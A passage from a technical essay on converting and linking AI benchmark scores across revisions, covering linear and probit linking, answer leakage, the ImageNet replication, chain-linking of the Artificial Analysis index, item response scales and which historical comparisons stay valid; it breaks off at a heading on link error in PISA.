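Linear linking and the constant shift can produce impossible or untested conversions at the ends of the scale. In the invented crosswalk, linear linking converts an old score of 15 to −1 and an old score of 100 to 74, although no tested system scored above 82 on the old version. The constant shift gives a negative score for any old score below 21. Equipercentile linking always stays within the range of observed scores, but only because it matches the highest observed score on one version with the highest on the other.

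A common remedy is to stretch the scale before fitting the line. The *probit* transformation replaces a percentage with the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Any value on this scale converts back to a percentage strictly between 0 and 100. Linear linking on the probit scale gives the following results for the same six systems.

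| Old score | Ordinary line | Line on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −1 | 6 |
| 80 | 56 | 58 |
| 95 | 70 | 82 |

The two lines nearly agree at 80, which is close to the observed scores. At 95 they differ by 12 points, and the data from the six systems aren't enough to determine which is right. This is a problem because the last and strongest systems tested on an old benchmark usually score near the top.

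Converting scores can't recover differences that the old version didn't measure. If three systems scored 97, 98 and 98 on a saturated benchmark, they might score 45, 60 and 75 on its replacement, but any formula would give them nearly the same converted score. Very low scores have a similar problem. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets about 25%, so old scores of 24 and 27 may not reflect any difference in ability. The College Board's table for converting new SAT scores to ACT scores stops at 560, with a note that there are too few data below that. A benchmark's conversion table should also stop at the scores of the lowest and highest bridge systems, or perhaps a little inside them.

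### Leaked answers

The formulas so far assume that systems with the same old score are alike apart from chance. That assumption fails when some systems have trained on leaked answers. Those systems score higher on the old version than their ability warrants, and lose the advantage on a new version whose answers haven't leaked.

Suppose a system can honestly solve a share p of the old tasks and has also memorised the answers to a random share m of them. Its old score is

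p + m(1 − p).

A system that can solve 70% of the old version's questions without memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a third of the rest, scores 80%. So does a system that can solve 80% and has memorised none. On an equally difficult new version where neither has memorised any answers, they would score 70% and 80%, so no conversion based only on the old score can be right for both. The same rate of memorisation also helps weak systems more, raising a score of 40% to 60% but a score of 85% only to 90%.

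Something like this could explain the differences in the invented crosswalk, where Fir, Larch and Oak lost 12 to 17 points and Hazel, Maple and Pine lost 25 to 29. If the first three finished training before the old version came out and the others finished afterwards, leaked answers would be an obvious possible cause. The average shift is about −15 for the earlier group and −27 for the later one, so the single shift of −21 doesn't fit either group.

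Dorans and Holland introduced a measure for this kind of disagreement, the *root-mean-square difference*. Moses gives the formula as

RMSD(x) = √(Σ w_g [e_g(x) − e(x)]²) / σ_new,

where e(x) is the conversion from all systems, e_g(x) is the conversion from group g alone, and w_g is that group's share of the systems. In the example, each group's conversion lies 5.7 points from the common one. Dividing by the standard deviation of 16.9 gives 0.33, about eleven times the value that corresponds to half a score point. A second version of the measure averages over all scores, which makes no difference here because each group's shift is constant. Moses also passes on a warning that the measure can hide how far two groups are from each other. The gap between these two groups is 11 points, twice the distance of either from the average.

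The maintainer should choose the groups before looking at the shifts, because someone who tries several groupings and keeps the most striking one will almost always find a gap that looks meaningful. Of the 20 ways to label three of the six systems early and the rest late, two would produce a gap as large as the one observed, so random labeling would produce one that large 10% of the time.

If the grouping is right, using a separate shift for each group makes the conversion much more precise. A retired system with an old score of 80 converts to 65 ± 8 if it finished training early and 53 ± 8 if it finished late. Much of the ±22 came from mixing the two groups.

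Besides leaks, a change in the mix of subjects can cause such differences. Moses reports that a concordance between ACT and SAT totals differs for men and women, largely because mathematics made up 25% of the ACT total and 50% of the SAT total. If a benchmark revision doubles the share of programming tasks, it will likewise need different conversions for coding models and general ones. It also makes sense to compare conversions for open and closed models, or for systems with different harnesses.

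Leaks are especially harmful to trends because they inflate recent systems' scores most. Suppose an early system scored 60 without leaked answers, and a recent one scored 80, with 10 of those points coming from leaked answers. The maintainer runs only the recent system on a new, equally difficult version, sees its score drop to 70, and subtracts 10 points from every old score. The early system's converted score is now 50, so the converted scores still show 20 points of progress, although the real gain is 10.

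Recent systems are the easiest to rerun, so a maintainer can test them directly on the new version and convert only the scores of systems that no longer run. The conversion would use only bridge systems that finished training before the old version was published. Fewer systems meet that condition, and the only ones still available may be open-weight models.

### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet, the most important benchmark in computer vision, tested whether a program could name the main object in a photograph. By 2019, developers had been tuning programs against the same test images for almost ten years, and many people suspected that some of the progress applied only to those images.

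Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set, following the original process as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that matched each label, using nearly the same instructions. Then they ran more than 60 programs from a decade of research on both the old images and 10,000 new ones. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images.

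Every program did worse on the new images. On ImageNet the drop was 11 to 14 points, and the best program fell from 83% to 72%. When a program was scored as correct if the right label was among its top five guesses, the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

The order of the programs hardly changed, however. The program in first place came third, the one in fourth place came first, and AlexNet, which had started the boom in 2012, was 64th both times. A straight line described the relation well:

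new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Both slopes are greater than 1, so a gain of one point on the old images corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones. The latest programs' scores dropped the least, whereas they should have dropped the most if years of tuning had produced fake progress. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting to the old test set was an unlikely explanation for the drop, although they could not rule out that it had inflated every program's score by about the same amount.

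This is reassuring for anyone who wants to convert scores, but it is weak evidence about today's language models, which may have trained on leaked answers. The image programs' developers had used the test set to choose settings, which influences scores much less than training on the answers.

The line also fits poorly at low scores. The weakest method in the published summary, from before the era of deep neural networks, scored 35% on the old images. The line predicts 19% on the new ones, but the method scored 24%. Below an old score of about 18%, the line gives negative accuracies. Recht and colleagues found that a line on the probit scale fitted better across the range from 21% to 83%. They also offered a possible explanation. If the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve in each test set, and a program's chance of success depends only on its skill minus the difficulty, then the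 two probit scores are related by an exact straight line.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder because of how people had selected them. For each image, they had recorded the *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object in question. They assembled three test sets from the same pool of photographs, using a different rule for each.

| Rule for choosing images | Average change from the old test set |
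|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers agreed | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest agreement | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, and any of them could reasonably have served as the new ImageNet. Yet scores differed by 14 points depending on the set, about as much as the whole range of scores among the neural networks that came after AlexNet. A conversion formula therefore applies to only one pair of test sets and can't be reused for the next replacement, even if the same team builds that replacement with the same method.

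The main result used the first rule, which should have made the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the new images were harder. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The unfiltered pool from Flickr contained many confusing images, and some of them got a high measured frequency by luck. When Recht and colleagues matched a new image to an original with the same measured frequency, the new image was more likely than the original to be one of these.

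In a simplified model of this process, a share

n / (n + k)

of the new test set has the intended difficulty, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers per image and k depends on the pool. With k at 4, a value that Engstrom and colleagues use as an illustration, ten workers would get 71% of the set right and 40 workers would get 91%. No finite number removes the bias completely.

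To test the idea, Engstrom and colleagues showed each old and new image to 40 fresh workers. In the first measurement, the new images had looked slightly easier than the old ones, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71%. In the second, they were harder, at 81% against 85%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

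Their result changes the explanation of the drop much more than the conversion. Most of the lost points came from harder images, so the programs were less fragile than the original paper had suggested. But the line still predicts how a program with a given old score will do on that particular new set, because the programs were tested on those harder images.

Benchmark maintainers can make the same mistake when they choose replacement tasks. Suppose they want tasks that systems solve 60% of the time, so they test each candidate five times and keep those solved three times. If most candidates are harder than that, many of those kept will have been solved three times only by luck, and the new version will be harder than planned. As with tasks chosen for correction, the maintainers need to run the new tasks again before they compare the two versions.

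## Keeping one scale across many revisions

A conversion formula links scores on two versions of a benchmark, but some benchmarks change several times a year. Measuring a trend over two or three years therefore requires linking a series of versions, including pairs where no system has scores on both.

### Ten versions in fifteen months

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten benchmarks that the company runs itself. Its methodology page lists ten versions of the index between September 2025 and November 2026. This table leaves out two small versions from September 2026.

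| Version | Date | Main changes | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Added command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench Hard) and customer service (τ²-Bench Telecom) | 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Added office work (GDPval-AA), factual recall (AA-Omniscience) and research physics (CritPt); dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 | About 50 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Upgraded or replaced three components; dropped IFBench | 60 |
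| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | New graders for three components; new version of a fourth | 63 |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Added AA-Briefcase (long office projects) and GDP.pdf (long documents); dropped GPQA Diamond | – |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Replaced the customer-service benchmark; moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR; revised three others | 58 |
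| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | Regraded all models on the new CritPt | – |

All ten components of version 4.0 had been changed or removed by the time version 5.0 came out, less than ten months later.

The leading score fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 arrived. VentureBeat reported that the company wanted to restore room for improvement because the top models had nearly mastered some of the old tests. By June, the leader had reached 60, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anyone who reads the last column as one series would conclude that the best system of October 2026 was weaker than the best of December 2025. The company estimates a 95% margin of less than 1% for the index, but bases that estimate on repeated runs of a single version.

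### Frozen ratings and moving scores

Artificial Analysis moves its whole leaderboard to each new version, so all the scores displayed at any time come from the same version. Before version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) also "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable while developers launched major models. When it announced version 4.3, it explained that it had then brought forward some of the changes planned for version 5.0.

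AA-Briefcase needed a special rule. AI judges compare pairs of submissions, and the results produce an Elo rating, as in chess. A model's rating can therefore move whenever new opponents join. To stop old index scores from moving too, the company freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index, and converts it with

(Elo − 500) / 2000,

limited to between 0 and 1. This counts for 15% of the index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase in October with a rating of 1812, which is worth 9.8 index points. A drift of 100 rating points would be worth 0.75, and only one point separated the top two models in the index.

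Freezing keeps published totals steady, but ratings frozen in different months may not be on quite the same scale. In September 2026 alone, the company changed both the judges and the statistical model behind the ratings. It has sometimes reset a component's frozen ratings after such a change, as it did for GDPval-AA during version 4.0. Freezing also means a model's official total may not match its current published component scores. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka shows the official total beside his own profile of the four categories and warns readers not to reconstruct the total from the profile.

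Artificial Analysis says most of its small revisions have little effect on the rankings. After the grader change in August, it called the rankings "largely consistent" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' scores moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. When the company revised AA-Omniscience, scores on that component fell by 2 points on average, but the median change was only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest.

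Version 5.0 had larger effects. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open-weight model, whose developer had not yet released the weights, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The announcement gives no conversion from version 4.3. It introduces a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability "on one continuous scale", but doesn't explain the method. Anyone building such a scale has to rely on systems or tasks that appear in more than one version.

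### Chain-linking

*Chain-linking* joins successive versions through systems with scores on neighbouring ones. It can be done with a regression:

log(score of system i on version v) = qᵢ + cᵥ + error.

Each system has one quality value, q, and each benchmark version has one level, c. The software picks the values that best fit all the scores. If a revision multiplies every score by the same factor, only c changes, because multiplying a score by a fixed factor adds a constant to its logarithm.

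Here is an invented series with three versions.

| System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spruce | 50 | – | – |
| Ash | 20 | 18 | – |
| Beech | 45 | 32 | – |
| Rowan | – | 50 | 27 |
| Willow | – | 60 | 40 |
| Yew | – | – | 48 |

Ash kept 90% of its score from version 1 to version 2, and Beech kept 71%. The geometric mean of these ratios is 0.8. From version 2 to version 3, Rowan kept 54% and Willow kept 67%, for a geometric mean of 0.6. Converting a version 1 score to the version 3 scale therefore means multiplying it by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so Spruce's 50 becomes 24. Yew's published version 3 score is slightly lower than Spruce's original 50 but twice Spruce's converted score.

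The errors in the links accumulate. If they are independent, the combined error on the logarithmic scale is

√(e₁² + e₂² + …).

Disagreement between the two bridge systems in each link gives standard errors of about 12% for the first link and 11% for the second, which combine to about 16%. Yew's score could easily be 1.7 or 2.3 times Spruce's instead of twice. Nine links with a standard error of 5% each would give a total of 15%.

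Errors add up faster when they all go in the same direction. Leaked answers are a likely cause of such errors. They can inflate the scores of recent bridge systems, which then lose those extra points at every revision, and the regression lowers the scores of all earlier systems as a result. If each link makes the old scores 3% too low, they are 24% too low after nine links.

Splitting a large revision into several small ones keeps more components in common at each step but adds links. The best check on the chain is to run an old system directly on the newest version. The chain predicts that Ash would score about 10 on version 3. If Ash actually scored 15, at least one link would probably be wrong.

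The regression also depends on each revision multiplying all scores by the same factor, and version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index did not do that. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29, a factor of about 1.5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap grew from 10 points to 20, a factor of 2. METR's time horizons have the same problem. Costa's estimated slope of 1.2 stayed between 1.13 and 1.28 when he left out any one of the seven systems.

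### Rebuilding the index from archived copies

Zhang and colleagues studied how quickly AI models lose market share and needed one measure of ability for models released between 2024 and 2026. They collected 77,531 observations of 785 models from Artificial Analysis, mostly from monthly archived copies of its leaderboard. To find when the index had been rescaled, they compared each model's index score in consecutive copies and looked for jumps in the median ratio.

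They found jumps in September and October 2025 and in February, July and October 2026. The median ratio of new to old scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 across the rescalings, so a typical model lost 12% to 44% of its score without any change to the model itself. Four of the dates fit the company's version history, allowing for the gaps between copies: versions 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1, then probably 4.2 and 4.3. The October 2025 jump has no matching entry. Either the company changed something without listing it, or the September change appeared in the archived copies in stages.

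Zhang and colleagues chain-linked the index with the regression above, but used one effect for each archived copy instead of one for each version, so they didn't have to know in advance when the rescalings had happened. They used the result only to check a scale they had built with a different method.

### Item response models

An *item response model* estimates the ability of the systems and the difficulty of the tasks together. A common form gives the chance that a system solves a task as

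p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the system has a 50% chance of success. The *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. A system whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1, and 88% of the time if a is 2. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, but uses the logarithm of the time humans take to complete the task instead of an estimated difficulty.

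Systems run on both versions link the two scales. Suppose that a is 1 throughout, the old tasks have a difficulty of 0, and an old system solves half of them, so its ability is 0. It solves 27% of the new tasks, so their difficulty must be 1. A newer system, which nobody ran on the old version, solves 73% of the new tasks, so its ability is 2. The formula predicts that it would solve 88% of the old tasks.

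Common tasks can do the same job. If both versions contain tasks of known difficulty, a new system's results on those tasks give its ability, and its results on the remaining tasks then give the difficulty of those tasks. In practice, the software usually estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once.

The test results don't determine where the scale's zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b, and so every prediction, unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every a also leaves the predictions unchanged. The analyst has to fix both the *origin* and the *unit*, or two runs of the software could give different numbers for the same results. Zhang and colleagues set GPT-4o's May 2024 release to 0 and use the standard deviation of ability among models with a listed price as the unit. Because the zero is arbitrary,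 it makes no sense to call a model with an ability of 2 "twice as able" as one with an ability of 1.

Their model treats a whole benchmark as a single item, and starts a new item whenever the benchmark's scores jump. It first turns percentages into log-odds, so that a straight line can describe how scores rise with ability:

y = α + λθ + error.

Here λ corresponds to discrimination, and α reflects how easy the benchmark is. The data cover 733 models and 40 items, with a median of 17 items per model. GPT-4o's May 2024 release has results on 17 items from 2024 to 2026, so it helps link scores across the whole period. The median correlation between observed and fitted scores across items was 0.88, and none was below 0.70.

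The chained index and the item response scale ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This doesn't test whether they agree on the distances between models, because stretching part of a scale leaves the ranks unchanged. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) gives an example from simulated tests, where rank correlations agreed to four decimal places under different estimation settings. It recommends comparing the share of all the test questions that each statistical model predicts a person will answer correctly, since the true share is known in a simulation.

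The economic results of Zhang and colleagues are more informative about the distances between models. They estimated how strongly a model's market share responds to one unit of ability. Their main estimate was 2.74, and several checks, including one that used the chained index, gave estimates between 2.50 and 3.00. If the two scales had spaced the models very differently, the estimates would probably have differed more.

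### Stitching whole benchmarks together

Epoch AI uses a similar method to join benchmarks that were never versions of one another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a system's score on a whole benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a short range of capability.

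Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs and others from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

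GPT-4's March 2023 release scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On the scale of Zhang and colleagues, the best models improved by 1.03 units a year. The two scales use different units, so these rates do not conflict.

As a check, Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, between METR's estimates on versions 1.0 and 1.1.

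They also compared predicted and actual benchmark scores. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is a weaker test, because the predictions were based partly on those same scores.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the live version, with new data and different numbering. Zhang and colleagues substituted it for their own scale for the models that appear on both. The response of market share to ability was 2.05 with Epoch AI's index and 1.85 with their own. The estimated rates at which rivals made models obsolete were closer, at 2.34 and 2.27. Different groups built these two scales, so their agreement is more convincing than the 0.99 agreement between two scales that came from one company's data.

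### What individual tasks add

Whole-benchmark scores are easy to collect, since developers usually publish them, but they hide how the tasks inside a benchmark behave. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both gives it about twice the influence, although the underlying data are the same. In a model based on individual tasks, the split would make no difference.

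Task-level data also help when a benchmark changes. An analyst can drop or re-estimate the few tasks that behave differently and use the rest as anchors. With only overall scores, the analyst has to either ignore the revision or treat the revised benchmark as entirely new, which breaks its link to the old version.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard needed task-level results to find which tasks translation made easier or harder, and Fithian needed them to find that difficulty hardly rises across part of METR's suite. But task-level results are often unavailable, so both studies cover far fewer subjects than Epoch AI's 38 benchmarks do.

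### Keeping retired benchmarks

A maintainer who drops a saturated benchmark also loses a link to older systems, whose scores on it may still differ widely. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested whether keeping such scores is useful. They collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model settings on 148 benchmarks and fitted a separate S-shaped curve for each benchmark. They then hid groups of related benchmarks, estimated the models' abilities from the rest, and checked how well those estimates predicted the models' order on the hidden benchmarks.

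The average rank correlation was 0.804 with only the ten benchmarks from version 3.0 of the Intelligence Index and 0.839 with all the available benchmarks. In a larger set of tests, which included models with fewer results, it rose from 0.765 to 0.802. These gains are modest, but they required no new benchmark runs because the additional scores already existed.

Keeping every benchmark gives too much influence to subjects with many similar ones. Lin and Lin therefore divide each benchmark's weight by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark, including itself, judged from their written descriptions. Two identical entries get a weight of one half each. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. This advantage could disappear when models had scores on different benchmarks from a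 group of similar ones, so Lin and Lin also developed a version that calculates the weights separately for each model.

The weighting protects against duplicates but doesn't predict better than equal weights. The rank correlations from the two were within 0.003 of each other, and a simpler straight-line model did slightly better than both. The fitting procedure is also a little fragile. Lin and Lin stop it after six rounds, and predictions from the full set of benchmarks got worse when they ran it for 48.

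### When the assumptions fail

Each of these scales describes a system with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. They cite an earlier Epoch AI analysis that needed a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", to describe models that are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

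Over a long series of revisions, what the score measures can also gradually change. Version 3.0 of the Intelligence Index included multiple-choice questions and competition mathematics, while version 5.0 gives half its weight to office work and coding. Suppose each version correlates at 0.9 with the one before it and is related to earlier versions only through that one. The first and sixth versions would then correlate at only 0.59. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the type of task matters. When they estimated ability from agent tasks alone, market share responded about 30% less strongly to ability than in their main model on the same sample.

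The methods also need each system to stay the same across versions, but a model's settings can vary even when its weights are fixed. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 35 on version 5.0 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. Zhang and colleagues combine a model's effort settings into one entry, so if the company tested different settings at different times, the estimated links between versions could include some of the difference caused by the settings.

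If no system or task connects the early part of a series to the later part, the data contain no information about the distance between them. The software may still give an answer, because the methods of Ho and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues both pull estimates towards typical values to keep them stable. An analyst should therefore list the systems that connect each period to the next, then re-estimate the scale without each one in turn to see how far it moves. Costa recommends planning these connections in advance. When Artificial Analysis moved its index from version 4.3 to 5.0, the unchanged components made up only 35% of the new version.

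Linking tasks also have to stay equally difficult, and it isn't enough to keep their names. The company's new CritPt component uses 40 of the benchmark's 70 questions, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. For a system that always solves those 30, a score of f on the full set becomes

(70f − 30) / 40,

so 84% becomes 72%. A weaker system that fails some of the 30 gets a higher score on the subset than this formula predicts. The subset therefore needs its own difficulty and discrimination.

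The shape of the curve is another assumption. Ho and colleagues use a logistic curve, and Lin and Lin use a probit one. Costa notes that neither is correct just because it keeps scores between 0% and 100%. As in pairwise conversion, the choice matters most near the ends of the scale, where scores start on new benchmarks and end up on old ones.

### Why old values change

In a linked series, a new result can change the estimates for systems that nobody has tested again. Suppose another system, Poplar, scores 50 on version 2 of the invented benchmark and 40 on version 3. The factor for the second link rises from 0.60 to 0.66, which raises Spruce's converted score from 24 to 26.4. Yew's score is now 1.8 times Spruce's instead of twice.

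Changes in the unit have a similar effect. If the unit is the standard deviation among all models, adding many very weak ones makes the unit larger, so the gap between any two existing models shrinks. Some revisions are predictable. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. As stronger models arrive, the difficulty estimates should fall, and the estimated capabilities of models that had already done well on those benchmarks may fall too.

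A maintainer can avoid this by freezing old values, as Artificial Analysis does for AA-Briefcase, but the frozen values come from calculations made at different times. Re-estimating the whole series calculates all the values together but changes numbers people have already quoted. Either approach can work, as long as nobody combines values from different releases. If a forecaster takes GPT-4's value from one release and a 2026 model's from the next, the trend will include any change in the scale between the two releases.

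Maintainers should therefore publish the whole series as a dated release, with the underlying scores, the code, and the choice of origin and unit, and keep earlier releases available. GPT-5's value of 2.65, for example, comes from the 2025 paper and can't be compared with values on the live Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different scale. Forecasters should take every point in a trend from one release, usually the latest. Someone checking whether a model met a threshold in an old contract needs the release that was current at the time. Zhang and colleagues could reconstruct the history of the Intelligence Index largely because the Internet Archive kept copies of the leaderboard.

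Each release should also list the largest score changes since the last one. Seeing that Spruce moved from 24 to 26.4 without being retested gives readers a rough idea of how much uncertainty the links add. A margin of error based on repeated runs leaves out that uncertainty.

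## Marking which historical comparisons remain valid

PISA, an international test run by the OECD, assesses 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science every few years. The United States rose in the 2025 rankings because other countries did worse, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. moves up in PISA test score rankings* (2026), so its higher rank is not evidence that American pupils had learned more. AI benchmark scores likewise support some conclusions better than others, so after a revision maintainers have to check each kind of claim separately.

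### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs across two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Score level | Alder would score 58 on version 2 | A run on version 2, or a conversion with an interval for a single system |
| Ordering | Birch is better than Alder | A converted gap larger than its uncertainty |
| Size of a gap | Birch is 4 points better | Shifts that don't depend on the score, or a well-measured slope |
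| Growth rate | The best score rises by 5 points a year | Shifts unrelated to release date, and an allowance for link error |
| Threshold | Birch has passed 60% | A conversion that is accurate near the threshold |

A system's score can remain valid even when its rank doesn't. If Alder ran on both versions, its score of 58 on version 2 is a direct measurement. But if a retired rival has a converted score of 55, give or take 8 points, nobody can tell which of the two is better. Ranks also depend on which systems are included. The UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England* warns that a country can move up simply because fewer countries took part, and a system can likewise move up a leaderboard when the maintainers archive stronger ones.

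The gap in points between two scores depends on the unit in which they are measured. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation that publishes computer benchmarks, divides a reference machine's running time by the tested machine's time, then takes the geometric mean over many programs. If SPEC changed only the reference machine, and the new one was twice as fast, all scores would halve. Two computers that had scored 12 and 8 would now score 6 and 4. The first would still be 1.5 times as fast as the second, but its lead would shrink from 4 points to 2. SPEC notes that the choice of reference machine never affects the relative performance of two systems.

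A revision can change the measured growth rate even when systems keep the same order. METR listed time horizons for seven systems on both versions, and their order was the same on each, but METR's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

A claim that an old system passed a threshold can remain valid even when the score conversion is very imprecise. If the system's converted score is 75 ± 10 (a 95% interval), it almost certainly passed a threshold of 60. If the score is 63 ± 10, the chance that it passed is only about 72%.

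### When two versions can form one series

Zhu and colleagues would link two versions into one series if the score shifts are roughly uniform and the ranking is stable. Otherwise, they would treat the versions as separate regimes. They also want maintainers to use paired tasks where possible, look for effects on particular systems, label the linked results by version and publish the bridge results.

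The rule gives no numbers for "roughly uniform" or "stable". A sensible limit for the first depends on what readers want to conclude. Suppose maintainers convert old scores with a constant shift, and the shifts of the n bridge systems have a standard deviation of s. The 95% interval for one converted score is then

± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where t comes from Student's t-distribution, as before.

| Standard deviation of the shifts | Interval with 6 bridge systems | Interval with 20 bridge systems |
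|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | ±1.4 | ±1.1 |
| 1 point | ±2.8 | ±2.1 |
| 2 points | ±5.6 | ±4.3 |
| 4 points | ±11.1 | ±8.6 |

The shifts are uniform enough to support a claim if the interval is smaller than the score difference the claim relies on. With six bridge systems, a standard deviation of 4 points is small enough to establish that a system has improved by 40 points since 2024, but too large to show which of two leading systems, one point apart, is ahead. The same two versions could therefore be treated as a linked series when studying long-term progress, but as separate series when choosing a model to buy.

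The rule is sometimes too strict if taken literally. For example, repairing impossible tasks raises the scores of strong systems more than those of weak ones, but old scores can still be converted well by dividing them all by a constant. Such a conversion works when the shifts can be predicted from the old scores, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to the shifts that remain after the best available conversion.

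The ranking condition has a different problem, because closely matched systems can swap places even when the benchmark has not been revised. If two systems' true scores differ by one point, and repeated runs of each vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their order will differ between two runs of the same version 43% of the time. Systems ten points apart will almost never swap. Maintainers should therefore compare the number of swaps between versions with the number between two runs of one version.

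A rank correlation also depends on which other systems are in the set. Suppose the top three systems reverse order on the new version. If seven weaker systems keep their places, the rank correlation for all ten is 0.95, and with seventeen weaker systems it is 0.99. Despite these high correlations, anyone who used the old version to choose among the top three would have picked the one the new version ranks third. Rank correlation also doesn't measure changes in score level. If every system lost 30 points, it would still be 1.

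Zhu and colleagues point out that a bridge works for only one kind of comparison. If developers entered complete products on the old leaderboard, each with its own harness, those results aren't evidence about the models alone, even if scores shift uniformly between versions.

### Six models on MMBench-Live

MMBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about images. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that automatically replaces its questions, using recent images from the web. An update produces about 5,900 questions, takes one to two hours and costs about $30. When people checked samples of the questions, 96% of the answers were correct. At that price a maintainer could publish a new version every week, but would constantly have to consider whether scores from different versions are comparable.

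The team ran six open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on the original and the new questions. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.83 for the models' average scores and 0.43 for their scores on individual types of task. The paper concludes that the update keeps results consistent across versions.

This seems too generous. With six systems and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.83 means that two or three of the 15 pairs swapped places. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04, but it appears to come from an approximation that is poor for so few systems. Counting all possible orders gives 0.06. The figure of 0.43 means that someone who needs a model for one type of image question can't rely much on the old ranking for that type.

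The correlations don't show whether the shifts were uniform, but another experiment in the paper gives some indication. Liu and colleagues built the new version mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. To check that the method didn't depend on GPT models, they rebuilt that version with Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL and tested the same six models on it.

| Model | Built with GPT | Built with Qwen | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
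| Qwen2.5-VL | 83.10 | 79.97 | −3.13 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 83.04 | 80.81 | −2.23 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.41 | 82.45 | +2.04 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.18 | 74.30 | −2.88 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 74.83 | 72.05 | −2.78 |
| InstructBLIP | 73.85 | 70.73 | −3.12 |

Five of the models lost similar amounts, between two and just over three points. Qwen3-VL gained two, and the order of the top three models reversed. The swap between Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL means little, since they had been only 0.06 points apart. But Qwen3-VL went from 2.7 points behind Qwen2.5-VL to 2.5 points ahead, which is probably too large a change to be due to chance in which questions were included. One possible explanation is that a Qwen3-VL model was used in building the second set and its questions suited a model from the same family, but one system isn't enough to confirm this.

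Scores from the two builds have an ordinary correlation of 0.92, but the builds rank Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL in opposite orders, each by more than two points. If Qwen3-VL's score is taken from one build and Qwen2.5-VL's from the other, the gap is less than a point. On these results, the scores are not interchangeable. The two builds can support an ordering between models that are much further apart than these two, but not among the leaders.

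### Link error in PISA

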